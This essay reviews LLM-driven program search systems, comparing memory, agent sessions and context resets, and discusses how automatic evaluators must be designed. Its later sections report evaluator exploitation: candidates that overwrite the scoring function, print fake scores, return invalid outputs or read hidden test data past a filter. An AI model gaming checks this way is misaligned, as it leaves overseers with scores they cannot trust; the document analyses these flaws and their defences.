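Whether weight updates help in general is still uncertain. Beck and colleagues used a different training method, which makes random changes to the weights and moves towards those that score well. On circle packing, the average score rose but the best score fell, and repeated attempts with the original model did better. Yuksekgonul and colleagues' TTT-Discover results are partly consistent with this. Training for the average score instead of the best one gave a running time of 1,986 microseconds, hardly better than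 the 2,061 without training. However, Beck and colleagues also tried versions that put more emphasis on the best attempts, and these did no better than the original model. Gupta and colleagues tested TTT-Discover's search loop without its training, so their results don't help resolve this.

A later system, Guidance-TTT, trains a small model to propose high-level changes but does not train the larger model that writes the code. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) explains that this concentrates the learning on strategy and avoids the cost of training the larger model.

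## What memory and sustained reasoning add

The search loops compared so far pass programs and scores from one model call to the next, and mostly fixed rules decide which programs the model sees. During 2026, several groups changed what is passed on, how the search is directed, or both. Some added a written record of what earlier attempts had aimed at and why they failed. Some also let a coding agent run the search, deciding what to read, what to test and when to change direction. The two additions are separate, because a system can keep such a record and still work in short calls.

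### Engram's notes

*Improving Coherence and Persistence in Agentic AI for System Optimization* (Karimi, Noorbakhsh et al., 2026) describes Engram, an MIT system that passes notes between agents. Each new agent starts with the task description and an otherwise empty context window. It first reads the research digest, a file in which every earlier agent has summarised what it tried, what it learned, what failed and what to try next. It then forms a hypothesis, changes the code, runs a simulation and compares the result with earlier ones, repeating this until it decides to stop. Before ending, it adds a summary to the digest and saves its code, logs and scores in an archive. Later agents open the archived files only when they need them, so old material doesn't fill their context windows.

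Their most detailed test was the data-copying problem, with 71 cloud regions and five copying jobs. A full integer program for it has about 2^50,410 possible configurations, so even the human experts' program, Cloudcast, solves a simplified version.

In the run that switched from a tree-based program to an integer program, the cost rose from $772 to $1,104 and then, after a failed attempt, fell to $644. A loop that always alters the best candidate would have gone back to the $772 program as soon as the cost rose. A loop with islands might have stored the $1,104 program but would rarely have chosen it.

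Over ten runs, each with OpenAI's o3 model and 100 evaluations, Engram's average best cost was $662, compared with $719 for FunSearch and $728 for OpenEvolve. The human design costs $626, and Engram's best run reached $625.

The MIT post *Enabling Long-Horizon Systems Research* attributes the recovery from $1,104 to the digest, from which a later agent learned why an earlier one had tried the integer program. But a single run isn't enough to separate the digest's effect from two other influences. Every agent's prompt in these runs included instructions to formulate the problem as an optimization and then approximate it, so the later agent had a reason to persist even without the digest. Engram's standing instructions also encourage agents to work through difficult designs, and results got worse when Karimi and colleagues removed that advice.

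The hint in the prompt was not enough by itself, though. OpenEvolve received it too but stayed with tree methods when it used o3. A comment in one of its best programs describes the absence of an integer-program solver as an advantage. Without the hint, one Engram run still reached $623 by building a tree and refining it with an integer program. The comments in that program show how notes can help. They explain that Agent 16 had set the record and that later agents had done worse because they tried fewer orderings of the destinations or broke ties differently, which scores alone would not have shown. Agent 18 therefore restored Agent 16's method.

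Karimi and colleagues also removed parts of Engram to see how much each contributes.

| Version | Average best cost |
|---|---|
| One agent | $902 |
| One agent that summarises its older context | $765 |
| Successive fresh agents that inherit only code | $700 |
| Full Engram | $662 |

Most of the improvement, $202 out of $240, came from starting fresh agents on the best code so far, without notes. Evolutionary search does something similar with every model call. The notes and archive contributed the other $38, but that closed about half of the remaining gap to the human design. The $202 figure probably overstates the benefit of fresh starts, because the single agent also ran fewer useful experiments before it gave up.

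Notes made little difference on some other problems. When the task was to reorder database tables so that a language model can reuse earlier computation, Engram scored 0.721 and OpenEvolve 0.714. On six further tasks with o3, the two systems nearly tied on three, and their confidence intervals were clearly separate only on transaction scheduling, where Engram led 3,919 to 3,714. This fits the idea that a record of reasons matters most when reaching a better solution means first going through ones that score worse.

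### What a stronger model changes

Results with newer models give reason to doubt the MIT post's claim that a loop driven by scores can't make the leap from trees to an integer program. In *CORAL*, Qu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran OpenEvolve with Claude Opus 4.6 on the data-copying problem, where it averaged $627.20 over four runs. Their own system, CORAL, in which long-running agents keep notes, averaged $618.40.

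The two OpenEvolve figures, $728 and $627, seem to be on the same scale, since Karimi and colleagues put the human design at $626 and *EvoX* (2026), whose set-up Qu and colleagues followed, gives $626.24. But some details differ. *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025), which describes an earlier version of this test, has ten copying jobs instead of five, and Qu and colleagues list a previous record of $632.70, which is worse than the human figure. Gaps of a few dollars between studies therefore mean little. These mismatches can't explain a drop of $101, although different prompts and starting programs could account for part of it.

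| Source | Model | OpenEvolve's average | Best average of another system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karimi and colleagues | o3 | $728 | $662 (Engram) |
| *EvoX* | GPT-5 | $852 | $659 (random baseline) |
| *EvoX* | Gemini 3 Pro | $708 | $624 (EvoX) |
| Qu and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | $627 | $618 (CORAL) |

The two middle rows need caution, because a few entries in *EvoX* give a best run worse than the average. Still, OpenEvolve did worse with GPT-5 than with the older o3, so a newer model doesn't guarantee a better result. The o3 runs had the hint about optimization, which may explain the difference.

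The most direct evidence against the claim comes from the Engram paper itself. With the hint and GPT-5.2 in place of o3, OpenEvolve did formulate the problem as an optimization. Without the hint, it still produced poor solutions. So a score-driven loop can find the right formulation if the model is strong enough and gets a hint.

Switching to an integer program may not have been necessary. In *Meta-Reflective Evolution Effectively Improves Production AI Systems* (2026), three evolutionary systems using Claude Sonnet 5 all finished at about $618, well below the human design, while OpenEvolve's cost remained much higher. One of the winning programs builds candidate trees in six ways, prices each with a copy of the simulator's cost formula and keeps the cheapest. One of the six is the Dreyfus–Wagner method, which finds the cheapest tree exactly by combining the cheapest trees for smaller groups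 of destinations. Engram with GPT-5.2 also used dynamic programming, the general technique behind this method, and reached $622. The earlier searches probably fell short because their approximations were crude, not because they used trees.

Moving from OpenEvolve to Engram saved $66 with o3, but moving from OpenEvolve to CORAL saved only $9 with Opus 4.6. Changing the model had a much larger effect. A single CORAL agent averaged $618 with Opus 4.6 and $849 with MiniMax M2.5, an open model, although the coding tool also changed. A stronger model can write a working version of a complicated method in one reply, so no later agent has to fix a bad first version. But the results also cluster near $618, which may be close to the lowest possible cost. If so, this problem has become too easy to measure what memory adds.

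### An agent that runs the search

Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentDiscover* that a search rule chosen before the run wastes what a strong model knows about searching. They cite the finding by Gupta and colleagues that no fixed loop reliably beat a simple baseline. In AgentDiscover, a coding agent both plans the search and writes the candidates.

The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated folder where it can run code. Its long-term memory is a database of candidates, the ideas behind them, which candidate came from which, and the lessons that earlier agents wrote down. The agent queries the database for what it needs, such as the best candidate for each idea, and receives only the results. That example query applies the selection rule of MAP-Elites, so the agent can use an evolutionary method for one decision and abandon it for the next. It can also write its own tools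 and run experiments before it submits anything.

Before each submission, the agent records the idea it is using and predicts the score. A separate server runs the evaluator, stores the result and replies with the actual score, the prediction and the distance to a target. When the agent stalls, or its context grows too long to process efficiently, it writes a lesson and stops. A fresh agent then takes over with the same database and tools. An optional meta agent reads the transcripts of finished sessions and writes advice on how to search.

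The kernel task comes from a take-home test Anthropic used for hiring. The aim is to make a small program run in as few cycles as possible on a simulated processor without changing its output. The starting version takes 147,734 cycles. Farahbakhsh and colleagues gave every system Claude Opus 5, the same evaluator and the same budget. The table shows the best cycle count at three budgets.

| Model spending | OpenEvolve | CORAL | EvoX | AgentDiscover |
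|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | 1,248 | 1,257 | 1,225 | 1,016 |
| $50 | 1,213 | 1,214 | 1,153 | 976 |
| $100 | 1,174 | 1,148 | 1,098 | 960 |

At $100, AgentDiscover's program needed 960 cycles, while the best rival's needed 1,098. AgentDiscover's result at $25 was better than any other system's at $118. Each column comes from a single run, so the three rows are not independent evidence. Earlier tests by Oved and colleagues showed that the ranking of search systems changes easily from one run to the next. The 138-cycle lead is at least wider than the 76-cycle spread among the three rivals.

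The same pattern appeared on five past AtCoder contests, where people write programs for optimization problems and are ranked by the quality of their solutions. With equal spending, AgentDiscover scored higher than OpenEvolve and EvoX on all five, and each of its programs would have won the original contest. OpenEvolve's would have finished between first and 37th. Counting the kernel task, AgentDiscover beat each evolutionary system on all six tasks. If it were only as good as one of those systems, it would have had a 1.6% chance of beating that system all six times.

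A sceptic about short calls needs this kind of evidence, because the systems used the same model and evaluator and spent the same amount. Besides relying on single runs, the comparison has two weaknesses. AgentDiscover's developers ran the tests themselves and left the rival systems on their default settings. OpenEvolve is also a fairly weak baseline, and a well-prepared simple loop with the same $100 would be a stronger one.

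On problems where evolutionary search already works well, the gains were smaller. In a comparison that limited each run to 100 candidates, AgentDiscover with Opus 4.6 found a solution to the data-copying problem that cost $618.00, against $618.40 for CORAL's. The two systems tied on packing 26 circles. On Erdős's minimum overlap problem, where lower is better, AgentDiscover reached 0.38077, beating June's best known value of 0.380868. Farahbakhsh and colleagues also corrected several flawed evaluators from earlier work before comparing scores.

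The kernel task also suggests how much the model matters. In the earlier tests by Qu and colleagues, OpenEvolve with Opus 4.6 got down to 2,740 cycles after 363 evaluations, and a single CORAL agent reached 1,350. With Opus 5, OpenEvolve reached 1,174, so the older kind of loop with a newer model beat the agent with the older model, though the two studies used different budgets.

### Why forgetting helps

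AgentDiscover's agent reasons over many steps, runs experiments and revises its plans, which is much closer to a researcher's work than a FunSearch call. Yet it works better when it regularly discards its context. In one run on the data-copying problem, every improvement came right after a context reset. Across all the experiments, a reset after more than five candidates without progress raised the chance and the size of an improvement.

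Part of the benefit is cost. An agent re-reads its whole context at every call. If each call adds a tokens, a session of L calls re-reads about aL²/2 tokens. Suppose a fresh agent also spends F tokens on finding out what its predecessors did. The average cost per call is then roughly

aL/2 + F/L

and it is lowest at L = √(2F/a). With a = 2,000 and F = 400,000, for example, the cheapest session has 20 calls. Providers charge less for text that a model has recently read, which favours longer sessions. A database that gives short answers reduces F, which favours shorter ones. AgentDiscover's server makes a similar comparison and, from the fifth candidate on, warns the agent when a new session would be cheaper.

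The other benefit is a fresh look at the problem. An agent that has spent hours defending one approach still has its arguments for that approach in its context, and Farahbakhsh and colleagues expect this to keep it on old ideas. A new agent sees that approach as one entry among many in the database. The evidence for this explanation is suggestive but not conclusive, because the agents mostly chose when to stop and may have done so when a new idea was easier to find than usual. Resetting a random half of the stalled agents would give clearer evidence.

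The researchers tested the meta agent's advice more carefully. They ran the search on a transaction scheduling task five times without advice and copied each run at three points. In each of the 15 copies, the meta agent read the transcripts and wrote guidance before the search continued, while the original run continued from the same point without guidance. The guided searches beat the previous best score within two candidates in 11 of 15 cases (73%), compared with five of 15 (33%) for the unguided searches. Within ten candidates, the figures were 87% and 53%.

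After two more sessions the advantage was less certain. The guided copy scored better in ten cases and worse in three, with two ties. If the 13 untied cases were fair coin tosses, a split at least this uneven would occur about 9% of the time. The copies also came from only five runs, so they were not fully independent.

Some of the gain from the advice may have come from the meta agent's better judgment, even though its instructions barred it from recommending particular ideas and it could not see the candidate programs or the evaluator. The search agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The main text of *AgentDiscover* gives Opus 4.6 as the meta agent, while an appendix lists Sonnet 5, and either is stronger than Haiku. Haiku might have gained less from reviewing its own work.

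So a reset helps when it removes the transcript, with its long arguments and abandoned plans, but keeps the scores, programs, tools and lessons. These records keep the search coherent over a long period, even though no single agent stays coherent that long. Keeping one agent in the same context for the whole project may make the results worse.

### Long-running agents and short calls with notes

CORAL's agents work for long periods and share a folder of attempts, notes and reusable tools. The system automatically prompts them at intervals to write down what they have learned or organise their notes. It also prompts an agent to reconsider its direction after several rounds without progress. With Opus 4.6, a single CORAL agent matched or beat OpenEvolve on all 11 mathematical and systems tasks, usually after only five to 20 evaluations.

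Qu and colleagues also ran CORAL without notes, which helps to separate the effect of memory from that of sustained reasoning. The table gives the scores of a single agent with Opus 4.6.

| Task | OpenEvolve | CORAL without notes | CORAL with notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel cycles (lower is better) | 2,740 | 1,601 | 1,350 |
| Transaction scheduling (higher is better) | 3,774 | 4,444 | 4,566 |

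CORAL kept more than four-fifths of its lead over OpenEvolve on both tasks when its agents could not write notes. The agents could still look at earlier attempts, so they had some memory, but most of the lead probably came from their work between evaluations. They read code, diagnosed failures and ran local tests, which often caught errors before a candidate reached the evaluator.

That advantage costs money, because an evaluation by CORAL may involve dozens of model calls, whereas OpenEvolve typically makes one. This comparison did not equalise spending. In the kernel test with Opus 5 and equal budgets, OpenEvolve and CORAL were practically level at $25 and $50, and CORAL led by only 26 cycles at $100. AgentDiscover's much larger lead suggests that how an agent manages its context matters a lot, although the two systems also differ in other ways, including the database and the meta agent.

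Notes were more useful on hard problems. On the standard tasks, CORAL's agents wrote one note or tool for every 20 attempts, mostly records of changed settings. On the kernel task and a difficult packing puzzle, they wrote more than ten times as many. They recorded which part of the processor was the bottleneck for the kernel, and for the puzzle they kept a folder of approaches that had never worked.

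Sharing notes can also make agents think alike. When four CORAL agents worked on the kernel together, 66% of new records came from an agent that had built on another's program, so sharing helped. But all four ended at the same best score of 1,103 cycles. *Organon* (Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) warns that shared experience can lead agents to follow the current leader and agree too early. The system it describes, also called Organon, keeps one agent for the whole task to plan the search. That agent can rewrite the search rules, the memory and its own diagnostic tools, but it gives each candidate to a worker in a separate workspace. On ten AtCoder problems, Organon's average was 20.5% higher than EvoX's.

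*LabBook* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler system that relies on notes instead of long sessions. It has no population or islands. Each round starts with the latest program and its result, a page of notes and the best score so far. The model can look up at most five items in a complete log of earlier attempts. It then writes the next program and rewrites the notes. This is still a search loop of short calls, but the model chooses which earlier attempts to read about.

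On 49 programming problems scored from 0 to 100, LabBook finished 6.1 points ahead of the best of three evolutionary systems when all used DeepSeek V4 Flash, and 6.9 points ahead when all used Qwen 3.6 Flash. It passed the final average of AdaEvolve, an evolutionary system that adjusts its own settings, after spending 30% less money with the first model and 49% less with the second. These averages cover three runs, so they are more reliable than most figures in this field. They show that cheap models can get some of the benefit of memory without ever working on anything for long, but not how much the notes contribute by themselves, because LabBook also dropped the population.

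### How the proofs of October and November 2026 came about

In each of these tasks, the agent receives a score after every attempt. The most famous AI results of late 2026 were proofs, and it is much harder to define a useful score for each attempt at a proof.

In October, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the worst-case time for any algorithm that solves 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables, n. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether the variables can be set to true or false so that a list of conditions, each with up to three variables, is satisfied. Refuting the hypothesis requires an algorithm that takes 2^o(n) steps, where the exponent grows more slowly than n.

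*A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) briefly reports that an internal Claude research model found the core algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. Researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. This account rules out human guidance during the discovery, but not earlier human work in choosing the problem and setting up the system. It does not disclose whether the tokens belonged to one long line of reasoning or many parallel attempts, or whether a score guided the work. Fourteen million tokens is not an especially large amount. If FunSearch's programs averaged 100 tokens, the two million programs behind its set in 15 dimensions came to 200 million tokens.

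AlphaEvolve scores a program by running it, but such a test could easily miss an algorithm that refutes the hypothesis. Suppose one algorithm takes 1.3^n steps and another takes 2^(100n/log₂ n). The second would refute the hypothesis, but it becomes faster only when n exceeds about 2^264, which is far too large to test, so an evaluator based on running time would have rejected it. A search could still have helped to find a finite building block, as AlphaEvolve did when its scheme for 4×4 matrices gave a faster method for matrices of every size. Anthropic's statement neither mentions such a step nor rules it out.

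*Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced its refutation on 26 October and attributed it to an internal AI system. It is unclear how that system divided its work or how much people guided it, so the result can't count as evidence for either long reasoning or search.

More is known about the human part in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the proof on 20 November. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes the release as 175,187 files of Lean code, about 17 million lines in total. Rubinstein compiled all the files and checked the proof with two separate programs, which found no errors.

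Alpöge had planned since student days to work on this problem, and had collaborated closely with Claude in the preceding months. The proof grew out of two ideas that worked together in a much simpler setting. Alpöge guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the full problem, and Claude worked out how to apply them there. Alpöge credits Claude with moving far ahead near the end. One of its decisive suggestions was to use a chain of about √X theta lifts for a sum of length X. Theta lifts are operations that carry functions from one highly symmetric setting to another.

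This looks like sustained reasoning that began with expert guidance. People contributed substantially early on, much like the mathematicians who noticed a symmetry in FunSearch's code, but here Claude did the hardest later steps. It is unclear how many agents worked on the proof, how many approaches failed, or how much of the reasoning fit into one context. Lean could confirm each finished step, but it gave Claude no measure of how close an unfinished strategy was to a proof.

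Anthropic has published more about an earlier result, a new lower bound connected with the Riemann zeta function. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic engineer who is not a mathematician, told an unreleased Claude model to make a serious attempt at the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns this function, and left the mathematics to the model. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. When Sumner told it to try again, Claude spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which went into much more depth, and found the bound. The two sessions used 31 million output tokens.

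The first session resembled many independent attempts, while the second combined long reasoning with parallel work. Human guidance was slight, though the instruction to try again mattered because Claude had stopped. This single case can't show whether depth or organisation made the difference, because the sessions differed in both.

Parallel work can also be done on a far larger scale. OpenAI told reporters that it used about 10,000 agents over 88 hours to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. If all the agents ran throughout, that is about 100 years of work. The Next Web reports that OpenAI and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disagree about how the project began, so the extent of human influence is in dispute. It is also hard to tell from the number of agents how long any one of them had to stay on track. Each could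 have explored a different idea for a few minutes at a time, or a few could have worked on the main argument for days while the rest checked details.

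## What an automatic evaluator must provide

Every search system so far, whether it uses short calls or long-running agents, depends on a program that scores its candidates. According to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, FunSearch works best when a problem has an efficient evaluator, a score that shows how much better one candidate is than another, and a skeleton with one isolated part to evolve. The skeleton matters less now that AlphaEvolve can rewrite whole programs, but the other two conditions still apply.

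These requirements are not a complete list, however. An "efficient" evaluator has to be both cheap to run and quick, and these limit a search in different ways. It also has to work without human judgment. On most problems, someone also has to make sure that the score measures the real goal and that a good score on the tested cases carries over to others. These last two requirements are easy to miss with cap sets, because the size of the set is exactly what mathematicians want to know.

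### Scoring without human judgment

A search that needs thousands of scores can't depend on a person to give each one, so the evaluator must run without human judgment. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) uses problems whose solutions are hard to discover but easy to check automatically. A deterministic program checks each answer, so the same answer always gets the same verdict. The check on AlphaEvolve's 593 spheres is of this kind. METR's task of designing new evaluations fails this requirement because METR's staff had to decide whether each design was useful.

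AlphaEvolve's users can have a language model grade qualities that are hard to put into code, such as a program's simplicity. No person then has to do the grading, but the model makes mistakes. Georgiev and colleagues list unreliable answers from cheap language models among the weaknesses that AlphaEvolve exploited.

### Cost and delay

Even a short evaluation time per candidate adds up over a large search. FunSearch used around a million candidates for its published results and could work with evaluators that took up to 20 minutes on one processor. At 20 minutes each, a million candidates would take about 38 years on one processor, or about 93 days with 150 evaluators running in parallel. The cap set search was practical because its evaluator had a 30-second limit, which reduces the 93 days to about 2.3.

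| Illustrative search | Candidates | Longest test | Total at that length |
|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch on cap sets | 1,000,000 | 30 seconds | about 8,300 processor-hours |
| FunSearch at its ceiling | 1,000,000 | 20 minutes | about 333,000 processor-hours |
| AlphaEvolve with expensive tests | 1,000 | 100 compute-hours | 100,000 compute-hours |

AlphaEvolve can spend 300 times as long on each candidate as FunSearch's ceiling allows because it needs roughly a thousandth as many. Still, testing 1,000 candidates for 100 hours each takes 100,000 compute-hours, which is a lot, especially on specialised chips. Testing in stages can reduce this. If a one-hour test eliminates nine candidates in ten, the total falls to 1,000 + 100 × 100 = 11,000 hours. This is worthwhile only if the short test rarely rejects a candidate that would have done well in the long one. A problem fails the requirement if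 each test costs a million dollars, since testing even a thousand candidates would cost a billion.

Slow tests can limit a search even when there is enough money to run them. Novikov and colleagues warn that they reduce the number of changes that can build on one another, unless many machines can share the work of each test. Some tests, such as waiting for a plant to grow, can't be divided. Even if every generation brought an improvement, the 15 successive mutations behind the 48-multiplication scheme would take 30 weeks with two-week tests, compared with 15 hours with one-hour tests.

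Testing many candidates at once reduces only the time lost to failures. In the earlier example, one proposal in 50 was an improvement, so the search needed 750 calls to find 15 improvements. If each test took two weeks, running them one after another would take almost 29 years. If each generation tested 100 candidates at once, the chance that at least one was an improvement would be 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. The search would then take about 17 generations, or 35 weeks. That is close to the 30-week minimum for 15 successive improvements, but it requires about 1,700 tests instead of 750. To finish sooner, the model would have to combine several improvements in one candidate, which requires more reasoning within a call.

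Georgiev and colleagues observed the same trade-off on an inequality about functions. Runs with 20 parallel threads beat the known bound much sooner than runs with two, but made more model calls in total.

### Scores that show partial progress

MAX-SAT is a good example of a problem with a graded score. The goal is to set variables to true or false so that they satisfy as many conditions on a list as possible. A candidate that satisfies 970 of 1,000 conditions scores higher than one that satisfies 950. Theorem proving is the FunSearch paper's contrasting example, because it is unclear how to score an unfinished proof.

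An evaluator can sometimes give a graded score on a pass-or-fail problem. For the kissing number, checking only whether 593 spheres fit would reject almost every attempt without distinguishing between them. Georgiev and colleagues had AlphaEvolve reduce a penalty. Spheres of radius 1 overlap if their centres are less than 2 apart, so each pair at a distance d below 2 adds 2 − d to the penalty. Moving two overlapping spheres slightly apart improves the score even if many others still overlap, and the penalty reaches zero only when the arrangement is valid. On a problem about cylinders that all touch one another, a score based on distances also worked better than a count of the touching cylinders.

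A graded score can still lead the search to a dead end. In the version of the Erdős discrepancy problem the team tried, the goal is to find a long sequence of +1s and −1s. For any step d, the running total of the terms at positions d, 2d, 3d and so on must stay between −2 and 2. The longest possible sequence has 1,160 terms. The evaluator gave one point for each valid term, plus a fraction that depended on how many of these running totals broke the limit at the next term.

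Without hints, AlphaEvolve reached 200 terms before its progress slowed. The researchers then suggested sequences that are at least roughly multiplicative. In a multiplicative sequence, the term at position 15, for example, is the product of the terms at positions 3 and 5. With this hint, AlphaEvolve reached 380 terms in the same amount of time. But a strictly multiplicative sequence can have at most 344 terms, so the hint probably led to a family of good sequences that could not be extended much further. The score rewarded every additional term but did not indicate whether the sequence could be extended to 1,160.

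### The real goal and untested cases

The evaluator for Google's matrix multiplication tiling rule measured the real goal by timing each candidate on the company's own chips, using matrix shapes collected from the code's users. The benefit of a change to one of Google's chip designs is less clear. AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit to save area and power, and the chip's designers confirmed that the circuit still worked. But Novikov and colleagues report that software used later in the design process independently found the same saving, so the better score at the earlier stage probably meant little for the finished chip.

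A good evaluator's scores also have to predict how a candidate will do on cases outside the test. The scores for FunSearch's bin-packing rule did this well. On a benchmark with 120 items, the size used in the search, the rule needed 5.30% more bins than the theoretical minimum, compared with 5.81% for best fit. With 1,000 items, its advantage over best fit grew to about two and a half percentage points.

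The sum-product problem shows how this can fail. It asks for a set of N numbers whose members have few distinct sums and few distinct products. In arithmetic modulo a prime, a known construction keeps both counts down to about N^1.5. AlphaEvolve found sets that did slightly better for primes near a billion, where N was about 31,600. After analysing the construction, Georgiev and colleagues concluded that the gain came from the small size of the tests. A similar construction in ordinary whole numbers keeps both counts to about

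N^(2 − c / log log N)

where c is a constant. The double logarithm grows extremely slowly. It is about 2.3 when N is 31,600, and doubles only when N reaches about 4 × 10^46. If the exponent were 1.5 at the first size, it would be 1.75 at the second, and it would continue to rise towards 2. So the new sets look better at every size a computer can test but eventually become worse than the old ones. Only mathematical analysis could reveal this.

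Testing a range of sizes catches more ordinary failures. In one problem, AlphaEvolve looked for ways to overlap thin triangles so that together they covered as little area as possible. Some of its programs did well when the number of triangles was a power of two but abruptly worse just above it. The researchers noticed this because they had looked at sizes between powers of two, and they got better programs by mentioning the jumps in the prompt.

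### Numerical and modelling flaws

Evaluator exploitation means scoring well through a flaw in the evaluator instead of by solving the intended problem. One example is the scheduler that handled only three of 300 transactions. A flawed evaluator may estimate a quantity badly, accept an output that isn't a solution, let a candidate interfere with the scoring, reveal the answers, or accurately measure the wrong thing.

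AlphaEvolve exploited the evaluator on the first problem Georgiev and colleagues tried. It had to find a function that overlaps strongly with every copy of itself shifted by up to 1. It could propose any function, and the evaluator estimated the overlaps numerically. It always eventually proposed a highly irregular function whose overlaps the evaluator overestimated, which gave it an impossibly high score.

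In a simpler case, an evaluator might estimate the area under a curve between 0 and 1 from its height at 1,000 points. A function that is 0 at those points and 1 everywhere else has an area of 1, but the estimate is 0. To prevent such errors, the researchers proposed allowing only step functions with a limited height and a fixed step width, whose areas are simple sums. They did not go back and test this restriction on this problem, but it had worked on several related inequalities.

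A similar gap appears when a condition has to hold everywhere but the evaluator checks it only at selected points. A function that should stay positive can dip below zero between those points. Rounding can also cause errors. Computers usually store numbers to about 16 significant digits, so ordinary code computes (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 as 0. On a problem from Fourier analysis, the team compared a fast evaluator that used ordinary arithmetic with a slower but more reliable one that used exact fractions. For bounds on how densely spheres can fill space, they needed extra digits and exact fractions to define a usable evaluator.

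A score can be computed exactly and still favour something useless. The team also searched for a counterexample to Sidorenko's conjecture, an inequality about how often patterns occur in large networks. Perfectly uniform networks always give exact equality, which is as close as a network can get without being a counterexample, so a search can easily settle on them. The researchers added a penalty for nearly uniform networks but still found no counterexample. For packing problems, they set the penalty for overlaps high enough that letting shapes overlap could never improve the score overall.

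### Invalid outputs, tampering and leaks

Farahbakhsh and colleagues found another kind of flaw when they prepared earlier studies' evaluators for AgentDiscover. In one task, a program must remove the noise from a signal. The score rewards correlation with a hidden clean signal and penalises frequent changes of direction. The evaluator did not check the length of the output, and one candidate returned only two values. Two points always lie on a straight line, so their correlation with two other points is perfect whenever both pairs rise or both fall. Two points also cannot contain a change of direction. This candidate scored 0.9259, while AgentDiscover's best score with the length check in place was 0.7948.

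| System | Original evaluator | Corrected evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | 0.6420 | 0.7286 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 0.8171 | 0.7635 |
| EvoX | 0.7306 | 0.7288 |
| CORAL | 0.8229 | 0.7790 |
| AgentDiscover | 0.9259 | 0.7948 |

AgentDiscover's lead over CORAL shrank from 0.103 to 0.016. The researchers ran the other systems again with the corrected evaluator, so some of the changes in their scores may be due to chance.

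The corrected score still doesn't measure the real goal. The true clean signal scores only 0.727, because it has oscillations and the score penalises them. All five systems beat that, so a program can score higher by making the signal smoother than the true one. The researchers kept the formula so that their scores would remain comparable with earlier work, but this makes a higher score on this task weak evidence of better signal processing.

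A missing check also spoiled the task of reordering a database table so that a language model can reuse earlier computation. One candidate discarded the table and returned the same long row repeatedly, which made reuse almost perfect. It scored 0.994, compared with 0.737 for the best legitimate program.

Other flaws let candidates interfere with the scoring. A candidate that runs in the same process as the evaluator can replace the evaluator's functions. On the signal task, one candidate replaced the correlation function with a version that always returned a billion, and scored 200 million. Another printed a score of a billion and stopped, and the evaluator accepted that number.

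Leaks can be harder to notice. In a load-balancing task, a program must distribute work before seeing the next workload, and the evaluator then tests the arrangement on that workload. The agent could not open the file of workloads, but the programs it submitted could. Candidates that read the file raised a measure of balance from 0.25 to 0.44, and a filter for forbidden words in their code failed to stop them. Other candidates printed the workloads they received. The evaluator passed this output back to the agent and used the same workloads every time, so later candidates could have the answers written into their code. In the strongest run, this raised the score from 0.153, the best achieved without cheating, to 0.201.

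### Why stronger search makes flaws more dangerous

A flaw in the evaluator that hardly matters in a small test can decide the result of a large search. Suppose one candidate in 100,000 exploits the flaw and outscores every legitimate candidate. A sample of 100 has about a 0.1% chance of containing such a candidate. For 10,000 the chance is nearly 10%, and for a million it is more than 99.99%. In evolutionary search the exploit then spreads, because later candidates build on those with high scores.

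The ordinary measurement error in the winning score also grows with the size of the search. If true quality and the evaluator's error follow bell curves with the same spread, and the score is their sum, then on average half of the winner's lead over a typical candidate is error. That error is about 1.8 standard deviations for the best of 100 candidates and nearly 3.5 for the best of a million. The winner's true quality rises by the same amount, so the larger search is still worthwhile, but its winning score overstates that quality by almost twice as much.

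A stronger model increases the danger because it can find flaws by working out how the evaluator behaves rather than by luck. On the signal task, OpenEvolve scored 0.6420 with the original evaluator, while AgentDiscover scored 0.9259 with the same language model. These are single runs, but they are consistent with the idea that an agent that can experiment before submitting is also better at finding loopholes.

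### Which defences work

Exact arithmetic is the best protection against numerical flaws, but it is often slow, so a search can use a fast approximate score for most candidates and a stricter check for the leaders. Without strict checks during the run, it may spend most of its budget refining an exploit. In the kissing-number search, Georgiev and colleagues only had to bring the total overlap below about 10^−20, because a mathematical argument could then turn the approximate arrangement into an exact one. Some of their other results still lack this last step. They found new spherical designs, sets of points that give the correct average over a sphere for a family of functions. The error was below 10^−8, but this doesn't prove that an exact design exists nearby.

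Held-out tests score the winning program on cases the search never used. For the tiling rule, Google used half of the matrix shapes in the search and kept the other half for testing the result. Held-out tests expose programs that fit the search cases too closely or contain memorised answers, but they don't expose errors that are also in the scoring used during the search, such as the missing fee in the engineer's measuring script.

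Isolation protects against tampering and leaks. In the corrected set-up of Farahbakhsh and colleagues, the evaluator's files never enter the agent's workspace. A server copies each candidate and runs it in a separate environment, usually without network access. The candidate receives only public inputs and returns only its proposed solution, in a restricted data format. Another process calculates the score, and the agent doesn't see anything the candidate printed. None of this would have stopped the two-value signal, which ran normally without breaching the isolation. Stopping it required a check that the output was a valid solution to the stated task.

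People are too slow to inspect every candidate, but they can inspect a few winners. When AlphaEvolve sped up code for part of Google's language models, the evaluator compared each new version with the original on random inputs. Experts also checked the final version for all possible inputs, which mattered because random tests could easily miss an error that affects one input in a billion. A short, readable program, like the data-centre rule, is easier to inspect than a long search procedure.

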